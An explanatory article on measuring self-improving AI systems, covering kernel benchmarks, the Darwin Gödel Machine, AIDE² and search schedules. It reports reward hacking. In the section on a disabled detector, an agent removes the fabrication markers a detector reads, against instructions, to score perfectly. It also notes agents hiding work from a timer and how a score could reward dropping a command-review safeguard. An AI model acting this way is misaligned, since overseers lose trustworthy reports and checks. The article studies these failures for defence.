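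On problems that chain several operations together, the fairer baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where shortcuts are easier. They cut the figure from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline correction then brought it to 0.90. Across the benchmark, 21.2% of problems were affected only by the baseline correction and 11.6% only by the hidden tests. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from a weak baseline, not from cheating. The models can also produce real gains. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chained operations in a 16-bit number format where PyTorch already uses the fast hardware.

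The rule for deciding whether an answer is correct can also fail. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) examines 60 problems from the same benchmark, which accepts an answer if each number is within a fixed distance of the correct one, plus a small percentage. With the 16-bit format, that distance is 0.01. On one problem the correct numbers are around 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros passes. Such an output passes on four of the 60 problems.

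Two incorrect kernels in the researchers' own results had passed this way. One had a recorded speed-up of 283×, which they investigated because it was physically impossible. The other had a believable speed-up of 1.74×, and they treated it as their best result for two days. Neither kernel came from a model trained against the benchmark, so a loose test can produce false successes without much pressure to exploit it.

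Agarwal and colleagues replace the fixed distance with one that scales with the answer:

relative error = size of (output − correct answer) / size of correct answer

The kernel passes only if its relative error is below 2% and its largest single error is within a similar limit. An output of zeros has a relative error of 100%, however small the correct numbers are, so it fails. The tests also check how much of the output the kernel has filled in and whether the output satisfies known rules, such as probabilities adding up to 1.

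Stricter tests can also hide real improvements. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement mistakes in 19 experiments, and two of those mistakes had done this. In one case, three correct kernels appeared to be wrong because the test had given them different random weights from the reference program. The team found four of the ten mistakes by running a handwritten kernel they knew to be correct through the whole procedure.

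Even a genuine kernel speed-up may be a poor measure of how much faster the whole model runs. In a 70-billion-parameter language model, the operations that such kernels could improve took only 8.9% of the running time, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate a realistic saving of 1.3%.

### A detector that the agent disabled

Hiding the test from the system being changed can fail as a defence, as an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows. Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop an agent from fabricating tool use, where the language model writes that it has run a command and describes the results without having run anything. Each version attempted three programming tasks. It earned up to one point per task for avoiding fabrication and, once it had managed that, up to one more for using tools.

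One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing fabrication. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the fabrication continued. The agent had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone. A rule that kept the highest-scoring version would have chosen this one over the version that reduced fabrication.

Hiding the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself didn't prevent gaming, because the agent could still change the records that the detector read. Hiding the code did help somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming more often when the agent could read the code.

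### Public scores and private scores in AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how AIDE² separates the score an agent sees from the score that decides its future. The system improves a research agent, which takes a program and a way of measuring its performance, tries many edits, and returns the version it considers best. While it works, the agent sees only a public score. The system then scores the returned program on private data and averages the results over T tasks:

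grade = (private score on task 1 + … + private score on task T) / T

A second agent reads earlier rewrites of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a new rewrite. The system keeps it only if its grade is the highest so far. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles from programming contests and improving agents' harnesses. Every version gets the same dollar budget for a given task, covering both model calls and running programs, so a rewrite can't raise its grade by spending more.

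In eight days the system produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a production agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private scores affected these decisions. Over the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a rule based on that score would have preferred them. They weren't necessarily worse than the incumbent, because some rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, within the variation between runs.

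The equal budgets also rewarded shorter prompts, which can leave money for more attempts. The original agent put the full history of its work into each prompt for drafting or improving a program. The final agent used a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were typically 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

The agent under test could not see the private data, but the data still guided the search because the rewriting agent saw every grade and the system kept the highest. The winning grade is therefore probably somewhat inflated. Srikanth and colleagues checked the results on four benchmarks not used in the run. In the table, ± gives one standard error and higher scores are better.

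| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After rewrite 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

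The final agent beats the original on all four tests, which is good evidence that the system found more than tricks specific to its own test. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on the contest puzzles but negligible on FML-Bench. The forecasting result comes from three runs of a single task.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on kernels, a kind of task that the run hadn't included. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel seemed at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in real use. The original agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the agent after rewrite 47 in 39%, the final agent in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%.

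These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, so it is probably real. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is three cases and could easily be luck. The measure also doesn't capture intent. It includes kernels that work well in isolation for legitimate reasons, and an agent that never sped anything up would score 0%.

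The grade may have discouraged reward hacking indirectly. Nothing in it penalised reward hacking itself, but the private scores did penalise programs that looked good only on public data. That is a similar fault, and a habit of avoiding it could carry over to kernels, so the decline is not necessarily a counterexample to the theorem about omitted attributes. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but the final agent includes an instruction to prefer solutions that will work on unseen data. It also has a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, though when the researchers replayed the runs, the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

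One change shows that the separation was incomplete. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail whenever one did, and the final agent includes a patch that works around it. The patch was a legitimate repair, but some of the rise in the grade may have come from it rather than from better research, and an agent that can repair its private scoring script may also be able to weaken it.

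The experiment doesn't show that the improved agent is better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues let the agent from rewrite 47 propose changes in three new runs and the human-built agent propose them in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the rewrite 47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one, and the researchers consider the comparison inconclusive.

### When safety is not in the score

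Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, a self-improving system could amplify harmful tendencies from one generation to the next. They monitored the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own code and found no harmful behaviour. That is weak evidence about how the agents would handle dangerous requests, because the benchmarks were ordinary programming tasks.

The formula SICA uses to score itself could lead an agent to lose a safeguard that no one intended to remove. Suppose an agent has a second model review each command before running it, which adds five cents and four seconds to each task. Removing the review would raise the score as much as a 0.9-point gain in accuracy, and if the benchmark contains no dangerous commands, the loss of protection would not lower the score.

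Whether safety falls depends on whether it competes with the scored objectives. It competed with them in Jiang and colleagues' trip-planning experiment, but in Yu and colleagues' secure-coding experiments safety and the scored objectives mostly improved together. Both studies measured safety directly during the search, so the designers could see whether there was a conflict.

*KernelBench-Verified* reports similarly mixed results for memory use, which is unrelated to safety. The original score ignored memory, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more of it than PyTorch. But on single operations, 82% of its kernels used less, because combining steps avoids storing intermediate results. On complete networks, only 36% used less. The models wrote these kernels without repeated selection, so the figures don't show how a long search would affect memory use.

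A designer therefore can't tell from a rising score whether safety is stable, and measuring safety takes many runs because unsafe actions are usually rare. Sixty runs without an unsafe action are still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the unsafe-action rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per version. A designer can reduce the number of runs by giving the full safety test only to candidates that have passed every other check. In the main AIDE² run, this would have required seven safety tests instead of up to 99.

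### Defences and their costs

Keeping the evaluator and its records outside the code that the system can edit would have prevented the fabricated-tool-use trick, but also some useful changes. The version that scored 1.67 honestly came from a line of agents that had first improved the logging of tool use, and AIDE² worked around a real bug in its scoring. With a protected evaluator, people have to find and fix such flaws themselves.

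Hidden tests need data that the system can't learn from, and they become less useful with repeated use. The four input tests in *KernelBench-Verified* are fixed, so a model could anticipate them. If an agent learns which tests it failed, it can adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Replacing the tests regularly solves this problem but makes old and new scores harder to compare.

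A designer can also forbid the features that make cheating easy. Lin and colleagues ban separate queues of work on the chip because agents used them to hide work from the timer. The ban also applies to legitimate kernels, but Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect large language-model kernels to benefit little from separate queues.

Physical limits provide another check. *SOL-ExecBench* estimates the shortest possible running time for each problem from the amount of arithmetic and data involved, and calculates

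score = 1 / [1 + (kernel time − shortest time) / (baseline time − shortest time)]

If the estimated shortest possible time is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A recorded time of 20 would trigger an inspection, because either the kernel is cheating or the estimate is wrong. The estimate is based only on the size of the data, so it can be too high for a kernel that exploits a real pattern in the values. A false result of 60 microseconds would pass this check, much as the believable 1.74× speedup went unnoticed for two days, unlike the 283× speedup.

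Capping the score limits how much a false result can gain. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, give incorrect kernels a reward of zero and correct ones

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speed-up))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.55, one twice as fast scores 0.77, and one ten times as fast scores 0.9999. A false 374× speedup therefore scores almost no higher than a false 10× speedup, though either still beats a real 2× speedup. The drawback is that a real improvement from 10× to 20× also adds almost nothing to the score.

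Tehrani and colleagues also use code analysis and a language-model judge to look for cheating. Such judges can catch faults that tests miss, but they make mistakes. In *KernelBench-Verified*, two models examined the 453 kernels that still appeared faster than PyTorch after both corrections. They agreed on six suspects, but people checked these and found that two were legitimate. Rejecting all six automatically would have discarded two good kernels along with the four bad ones. At that rate, it is practical to have people check only the flagged cases. Sending unusually large gains to a person as well, as the Infinity Machine does, would catch a 283× gain but probably not a 1.74× one.

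## Short tests that stand in for long runs

A test can also mislead because it is much shorter than the work it is supposed to predict. Designers shorten tests to save time. Trying 700 changes takes 58 days if each one needs a full two-hour training run, but about two and a half days if each run is cut to five minutes.

Testing a coding agent on a random sample of ten tasks instead of all 500 makes its score noisier but doesn't bias comparisons between versions. Training a model for five minutes instead of two hours favours versions that learn fastest at the start. Repeating the five-minute test reduces the noise but not this bias.

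### Successive halving and the slow starter

Successive halving gives the candidates that survive each short test a longer one. It doesn't have to drop half of them each time. By default, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) keeps a third of the candidates and triples the budget for each. The table shows one of its schedules for tuning a small image classifier, where the budget is the number of passes over the training data.

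| Round | Candidates | Passes each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule takes 324 passes, enough to train only four candidates in full. Training all 27 in full would take 2,187.

Suppose 26 of the candidates are ordinary and one is a slow starter, with these error rates after t passes:

ordinary: 10% + 30%/t

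slow starter: 6% + 90%/t

After three passes, the slow starter has an error rate of 36%, compared with 20% for the others, so the system drops it in the first round. Its error rate would have matched theirs at 15 passes and fallen to 7.1% after 81, compared with 10.4% for the others.

Li and colleagues show that an early ranking is certain to be right once each candidate's score differs from its final value by no more than half the gap between the final values. Here the final error rates are 10% and 6%, so each candidate has to be within two percentage points of its final rate. The ordinary candidates reach that range after 15 passes and the slow starter after 45. A designer can't calculate in advance how many passes are needed, because that depends on the curves the tests are meant to reveal.

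Hyperband deals with this by running several schedules. With a maximum of 81 passes, its five schedules start with 81 candidates at one pass each, 27 at three passes, nine at nine passes, six at 27 and five at 81. The slow starter would survive the first cut only in the schedules that start at 27 or 81 passes, which together try 11 candidates. If one candidate in 27 is a slow starter like this, the chance that those 11 include one is about one in three.

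Aggressive cuts often work well. On the small image classifier, the schedule in the table did best over 70 trials, and Hyperband came close. In two of three tests on a larger network, the schedule with the most candidates and the shortest first round beat every other method, including Hyperband. But the candidates in these tests were random settings, and many were probably poor. A self-improving system mostly tests small edits to a version that already works, so the candidates' final scores are closer together and ranking them reliably takes longer runs.

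### Short-horizon bias

Successive halving may drop a good candidate by accident. Repeatedly tuning a setting for the best short-term score can do more harm, because each adjustment moves the setting further towards whatever the short test favours. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies this effect in learning-rate tuning.

They began with a simple model of training called a noisy quadratic. The loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. At each step, the learner moves towards a noisy estimate of the lowest point, much as real training estimates the right direction from a small batch of data. In a direction with curvature h, a step with learning rate α changes the expected excess loss (the loss above the minimum) as follows:

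new excess = (1 − αh)² × old excess + ½α²h²

The first term is what remains of the old excess after the step, and the second is the error the noise adds. This version uses Wu and colleagues' noise level and leaves out momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

Suppose there are only two directions. The steep one has a curvature of 1 and an excess loss of 0.5, and the flat one has a curvature of 0.001 and an excess loss of 5. The table compares learning rates of 0.1 and 1.

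| Steps taken | Excess loss at rate 0.1 | Excess loss at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.07 | 5.40 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 1.18 |
| 1,000, then 50 more at rate 0.1 | 4.08 | 0.70 |

The lower rate does better at first because it quickly removes most of the excess in the steep direction, where the higher rate keeps overshooting. But in the flat direction, each step removes only 0.02% of the excess at the lower rate, compared with 0.2% at the higher rate. Any test shorter than about 56 steps favors the lower rate. The better plan is to use the higher rate for most of the run and the lower rate at the end, but until the run is well under way, this looks worse than using the lower rate throughout.

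Wu and colleagues used 1,000 directions and ran the learner for 250 steps. Choosing the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimise the loss one step later gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed values reached 42.19, and a schedule planned for all 250 steps reached 4.25. The planned schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. Looking one step ahead works perfectly well if there is no noise or if the curvature is the same in every direction, but training a neural network usually involves both noise and uneven curvature.

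They found the same bias when training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. A schedule tuned for the first 100 steps lowered the learning rate much too fast. After 20,000 steps, its training loss was over 1,000 times that of a schedule tuned for the full length, though the error rates differed less. Removing the noise from the short test by reusing a single batch of data for each look ahead didn't help, because the tuning then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

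A short test can also be a complete run, with its own large steps at the start and small ones at the end. This avoids comparing runs that haven't reached their final phase, but the best settings may still depend on the run's length. Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, gave every run a complete schedule and tried three learning rates. The best was 0.016 for short runs and 0.008 for runs four times as long, so a rate chosen from the short runs would have been too high for the long ones. They used two random seeds, and 0.016 was the highest rate they tried.

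### When extra steps are worth less

Shen and Li mainly studied a tradeoff between the speed of each training step and how much the model learns from it. Their language models pass text through the same layers about 16 times. Training can send corrections back through the last eight of these repetitions or only the last four. Using four takes about 18% less time per step, which allows about 22% more steps in the same total time, but the model learns slightly less from each one.

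Given equal training time, a model with 144 million parameters did better with four repetitions than with eight on all five random seeds. When Shen and Li quadrupled the training time, the lead shrank on all four seeds they tested, and eight repetitions did better on three of them. With a 388-million-parameter model, the lead also shrank, but four repetitions remained better on both seeds. The differences are small, at most 0.02 on a loss of about 3.3 in the short runs.

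The lead shrank because extra steps help less late in training. On the three seeds with the necessary control runs, the benefit of the extra steps fell by 0.020 to 0.025 as the budget grew, while the benefit of sending corrections back further fell by only 0.003 to 0.006. For the same reason, a self-improving system that tests its candidates briefly may overvalue time-saving patches.

### Two agents that ran their own experiments

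In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a coding agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the result improves and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy presents the fixed time limit as a way to find the best model the user's own machine can train in five minutes, a narrower aim than finding the best training method.

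Changes found on a smaller model nevertheless sped up the training of a larger one. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training the larger model 11% faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tuned a model with a depth setting of 12, and Karpathy then applied the changes to one with a depth of 24. The time to train that model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A second round cut it to 1.65 hours, according to an online exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026). Some of the second round's gains came from additions to the model's design, which the agent made after Karpathy told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun.

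The 11% gain is good evidence that the 20 changes helped as a group, because the search hadn't used the larger model. It doesn't show that every change helped. Twenty changes that each saved 0.6% would produce an 11% gain, but so would 15 that each saved 1% and five that each lost 0.7%.

In a longer experiment, the effects of some changes did reverse. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that worked for ten weeks on the design of an image classifier. The agent ran about 100 experiments, using around 2,400 GPU-hours. It began with a model of about 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and later moved to 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table shows how three training methods affected accuracy, in percentage points.

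| Training method | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain answers) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the network during training) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three methods discourage a model from memorising its training data. A larger model can memorise more, which plausibly explains why the methods helped it but not the smaller one. But the dataset changed along with the model, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that differences in how they evaluated the two phases may explain part of the reversal. The smallest effects could also be due to chance.

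The agent had carried over its old settings without checking them. It retested them only after a person told it to retune its training methods for the new scale, and then needed several experiments to correct them.

The changes from autoresearch may have transferred better because it doubled the depth of a language model but kept the same kind of task, while Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved to a different dataset with ten times as many classes. The two results are also less contradictory than they look, because a group of 20 changes can help overall even if the effects of three of them reverse.

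### An acceptance rule that looks one change ahead

Both agents kept a change only if it beat the current design, a rule that Safdar and Saadeldin point out is greedy hill-climbing. An agent following this rule can't return to an earlier design or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. Even with a full-length test of every candidate, the agent would still judge each change only by its immediate result.

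Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe edits to this rule and the workflow around it. During one stretch of 29 experiments, the agent mostly varied existing settings and accepted only six changes, which gained an average of 0.17 points each. They then gave it access to research papers, allowed it to change the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76% with the same underlying language model.

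The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, however, because the rule stayed the same while several other parts of the workflow changed. Some of the caution also seems to come from the agent. After a bold idea failed, it proposed several safe ones in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest keeping a few designs in parallel and reserving some experiments for untried mechanisms, but they haven't tested either suggestion.

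### Training a model to fit the test

A short test can also change what a model can do. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a limit on the length of each answer. Correct answers earned a reward of one, and wrong or unfinished answers earned zero. The table compares the original Qwen3.5-4B with a version trained with an 8,000-token limit. Both attempted problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, under different length limits.

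| Tokens allowed | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

An acceptance rule that tested both models at 8,000 tokens would measure a gain of 41 points, but the same change is a loss of 22 points at 64,000 tokens. When training was limited to 4,000 tokens, the average over three seeds was a gain of 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens and a loss of 30.2 at 64,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models and in all 18 of their main training runs.

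The original model does badly at the 8,000-token limit mainly because it reaches the limit before finishing, which happened on 95% of the problems. Training rewards answers that finish within the limit, so the model learns to reason briefly and continues to do so when the limit is raised. At the 64,000-token limit, the model trained with a 4,000-token limit used an average of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original.

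Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to restore the lost accuracy by making this model think for longer. They removed its final answer and told it to continue, up to four times, but its AIME score at 64,000 tokens stayed the same. Training the model to stay closer to the original preserved more of the benefit from longer answers but reduced the gain within the limit. Giving unfinished attempts a little extra room to state an answer during training largely prevented the problem but removed most of that gain.

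The shorter answers are an advantage on tasks that need less reasoning. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 1.0 point below on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Its answers averaged 4,560 tokens on the science questions, compared with 11,150 for the original, and 8,310 on the programming tasks, compared with 38,320. An operator might well accept slightly lower scores in exchange for much shorter answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy and answer length at several limits.

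Selecting harnesses under a time limit could have a similar effect. SICA's versions competed under a five-minute limit, so their scores don't show whether the winner could make good use of an hour.

### How often small runs pick the winner

The clearest measurement of how well small runs predict large ones comes from *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They trained 1,050 language models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. For pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better with the largest.

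When 25 datasets were compared in pairs, models with 150 million parameters picked the one that did better in large runs about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They got about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Each small run took only about 2% of the computation of a large one, because the amount of training data grew in proportion to the size of the model. That is a good tradeoff, but a patch to the current system may make less difference than switching datasets, and a small test would then be wrong more often.

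The reliability of a small run also depends on what it measures. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable from very small runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the runs were nearly full-sized. Small models fail almost all the tasks in two coding benchmarks, so their success rates don't show which training dataset is better. But a model that never produces the right program may still give it a higher probability after training on better data. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability instead of the success rate, prediction accuracy for the coding benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. This didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

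Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to the largest. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation. Extrapolation can in principle predict that two datasets' curves will cross, which ranking at one size cannot. The curves seemed to cross often, but real crossings were hard to tell apart from noise.

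### Recording, retesting and extrapolating

Small runs alone can't show how well they predict large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) therefore calls for further experiments at a larger scale. It also cites evidence that using small models to choose training data stops working when other training settings change. So a method that used to predict correctly may fail after the system accepts a few changes to its training code.

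Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which the system accepted each change, including the model size, the dataset and the length of training. When one of these conditions changes, the system can automatically retest its most important findings. Without this record, it cannot distinguish a setting tested on the current problem from one left over from an earlier phase.

The retest should use a second scale, even if the full scale is too expensive. Most candidates have already failed by then, so the retest takes far less time than testing all of them at that scale. In autoresearch, it would cover 20 changes instead of 700. Removing one change at a time from the final version would take 20 runs of about 1.8 hours, or 36 hours, but an effect of 0.6% would be hard to see in a single run. The designer could instead remove the changes in groups of five, then examine only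 the groups whose removal speeds up training or barely slows it.

Extrapolating from several budgets can help decide which candidates deserve a longer test. In the successive-halving example, suppose the system had also given the slow starter nine passes. Its error rate would have fallen from 36% to 16%, while an ordinary candidate's fell from 20% to 13.3%. If the error follows a curve of the form a + b/t, the final error rate is

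a = 1.5 × (error after 9 passes) − 0.5 × (error after 3 passes)

This gives 6% for the slow starter and 10% for the ordinary candidate, so the system could identify the slow starter as worth keeping while it was still behind.

The prediction is more sensitive to noise than the ranking is. If the measurement after nine passes is one point too high, the predicted final error is 1.5 points too high. The prediction also depends on having chosen the right kind of curve, which takes a third result to check. The curve predicts an error rate of 9.3% for the slow starter after 27 passes. If the measured rate is far from that, the system should rely on a full-length run instead.

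## Choosing between a better score now and faster improvement later

Even a full-length test measures only how well a candidate works today. Some changes also affect how quickly the system improves afterwards, and a few affect only that. For example, an agent might start keeping notes on which earlier patches to its own code failed and why. The notes don't help it repair other code, so its benchmark score stays the same, but its later patches to itself may be better.

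Suppose change X adds five points to the score immediately, and the system continues to gain one point per round as before. Change Y adds nothing now but raises the gain to 1.5 points per round. Both rewrite the same part of the code, so the system can adopt only one. After n rounds, the total gains are

X: 5 + n

Y: 1.5n

X and Y end up level when n = 5/0.5 = 10. With five rounds left, X ends up ahead by 10 points to 7.5. With 20 rounds left, Y ends up ahead by 30 points to 25. The better choice therefore depends on how many rounds are left, but an acceptance rule that keeps only higher-scoring candidates would reject Y regardless of that number.

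This calculation counts only the final version's score. If the system does useful work while it is improving, Y also has to make up for the rounds it spent behind. If we add up the scores after every round, Y catches up after 19 rounds instead of 10.

Future rounds may also be worth less than present ones, because a new language model could make the harness obsolete. Suppose the work has a fixed chance of ending after each round, with no other limit on the number of rounds. X and Y then have the same expected total if that chance is 10%, and X is better if it is higher.

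Y's effect may not last either. If the extra half point shrinks by 10% each round, the total extra gain approaches 0.5/0.1 = 5 points, so Y never overtakes X. If it shrinks by 5% each round, Y takes the lead after 14 rounds. If it doesn't shrink but there is an even chance that Y has no effect, Y's expected gain matches X's only after 20 rounds.

A designer can't easily test Y's effect directly. After one round the effect is half a percentage point, and by the earlier sample-size formula, telling 55% from 55.5% takes about 155,000 tasks per version. Patches also vary in quality by chance, so a single good round is weak evidence about the version that wrote the patch.

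Similar crossovers occur between research agents. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* points out that an agent that starts behind but uses feedback well may overtake one that improves more slowly. *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that different models did better over different time windows of this benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research.

### Keeping weaker versions as starting points

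The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't have to choose between X and Y, because its archive keeps both. In each round it picks a parent at random, with better odds for versions that score well and have few children. *Hyperagents*, which describes a later system with a similar rule, gives the formula

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

where the midpoint is the average of the three best scores so far. If the midpoint is 50%, a version that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. A version that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to build on it.

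Two of the versions that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants eventually beat every earlier version. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Similarly, a rule that required an immediate reduction in resource use would have rejected ParetoSaddler's patch, which was useful but used more resources. Some of the apparent drops in score may be noise, though, since Zhang and colleagues tested most versions on 60 tasks or fewer.

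Another experiment removed the archive, so the system always built on its latest working version. It did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made later improvements harder. This shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier versions, but not that weak versions make useful parents, since a system that always returned to its best version would also have escaped the bad change.

In another control run, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agent could not improve the patches. Progress tapered off early, which is better evidence that some changes worked like Y, raising the quality of later patches.

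The gains partly carried over to another language model. The system had run on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the corresponding figures were 35.6% and 36.8%. A designer who expects to replace the model soon therefore has good reason to discount future gains from the harness, but the size of the discount depends heavily on the benchmark.

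The rule for choosing parents lowers a version's odds of being chosen by the same amount for each working child, whether that child is excellent or useless. It therefore ignores useful information about which versions produce good children.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this information. Wang and colleagues call a version together with all its descendants a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define a version's improvement potential, or clade metaproductivity (CMP), as

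CMP(a) = E[ U(best version in a's clade when the budget runs out) ]

Here U is the share of tasks a version solves, "best" means the version the system would select, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue after building on a. The clade includes a itself, so with no budget left, a version's potential equals its own performance. In the earlier example, X has the greater potential with five rounds left, and Y does with 20.

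Nobody can observe this quantity during a run, so the system estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose version P has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two descendants have solved 5 of 10 and 3 of 10. P's clade, meaning P and its descendants, has solved 20 of 40, or 50%. Version Q has solved 9 of 20, but its descendants have solved 14 of 20 and 16 of 20, so its clade has solved 39 of 60, or 65%. Q therefore has the higher estimated potential, even though P's own score is higher (60% versus 45%).

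Pooling gives more data per estimate, which helps when each test uses a lot of resources. But the estimate is an average, while the definition is based on the best version in the clade, so one excellent descendant among many poor ones may go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing strong versions more often. If a clade contains one version that solves 30% of tasks and another that solves 70%, testing them equally gives an estimate of 50%. Giving the stronger version four fifths of the tests raises the estimate to 62%.

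The estimate also reacts slowly to a rising trend. In the earlier example, if each version gets the same number of tests, Y's newest descendant is ahead after 10 rounds, but the average for Y's clade overtakes the average for X's only after 20. This delay does limited harm because the system can build directly on Y's newest descendant, which has its own estimate.

The search repeats the following steps, where N is the number of tests run so far.

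1. If the number of versions is no greater than N^0.6, create a new version. Otherwise, test an existing one. This allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
2. To create a version, draw a random success rate for every existing version from the range that its clade's results make plausible. The version with the highest draw modifies itself.
3. To test a version, make the same kind of draw using each version's own results only, and give the winner one more task.

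Choosing by random draws in this way is called Thompson sampling. For a clade with s successes and f failures, the draw comes from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)), where τ = total budget / remaining budget

A Beta distribution describes the plausible success rates given the results, and it narrows as results accumulate. When τ is near 1, a random draw from P's distribution is higher than one from Q's about one time in 15, so the system occasionally builds on P in case the estimates are wrong. When only a tenth of the budget is left, τ is 10 and P's draw is almost never higher.

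At the end, the system returns the version with the highest cautious estimate, meaning a success rate that the version almost certainly exceeds, judging by its results. A version that has solved 45 of 60 tasks (75%) therefore beats one that has solved 8 of 10 (80%).

Testing one task at a time also saves effort. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version in fixed batches, so a version that has failed nine tasks in a row still gets a tenth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can use that tenth test on an older version with better prospects instead.

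### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could do what the original Gödel machine does by proof. They assume that

- only the final agent counts, with no reward for work done along the way
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before
- proofs are free
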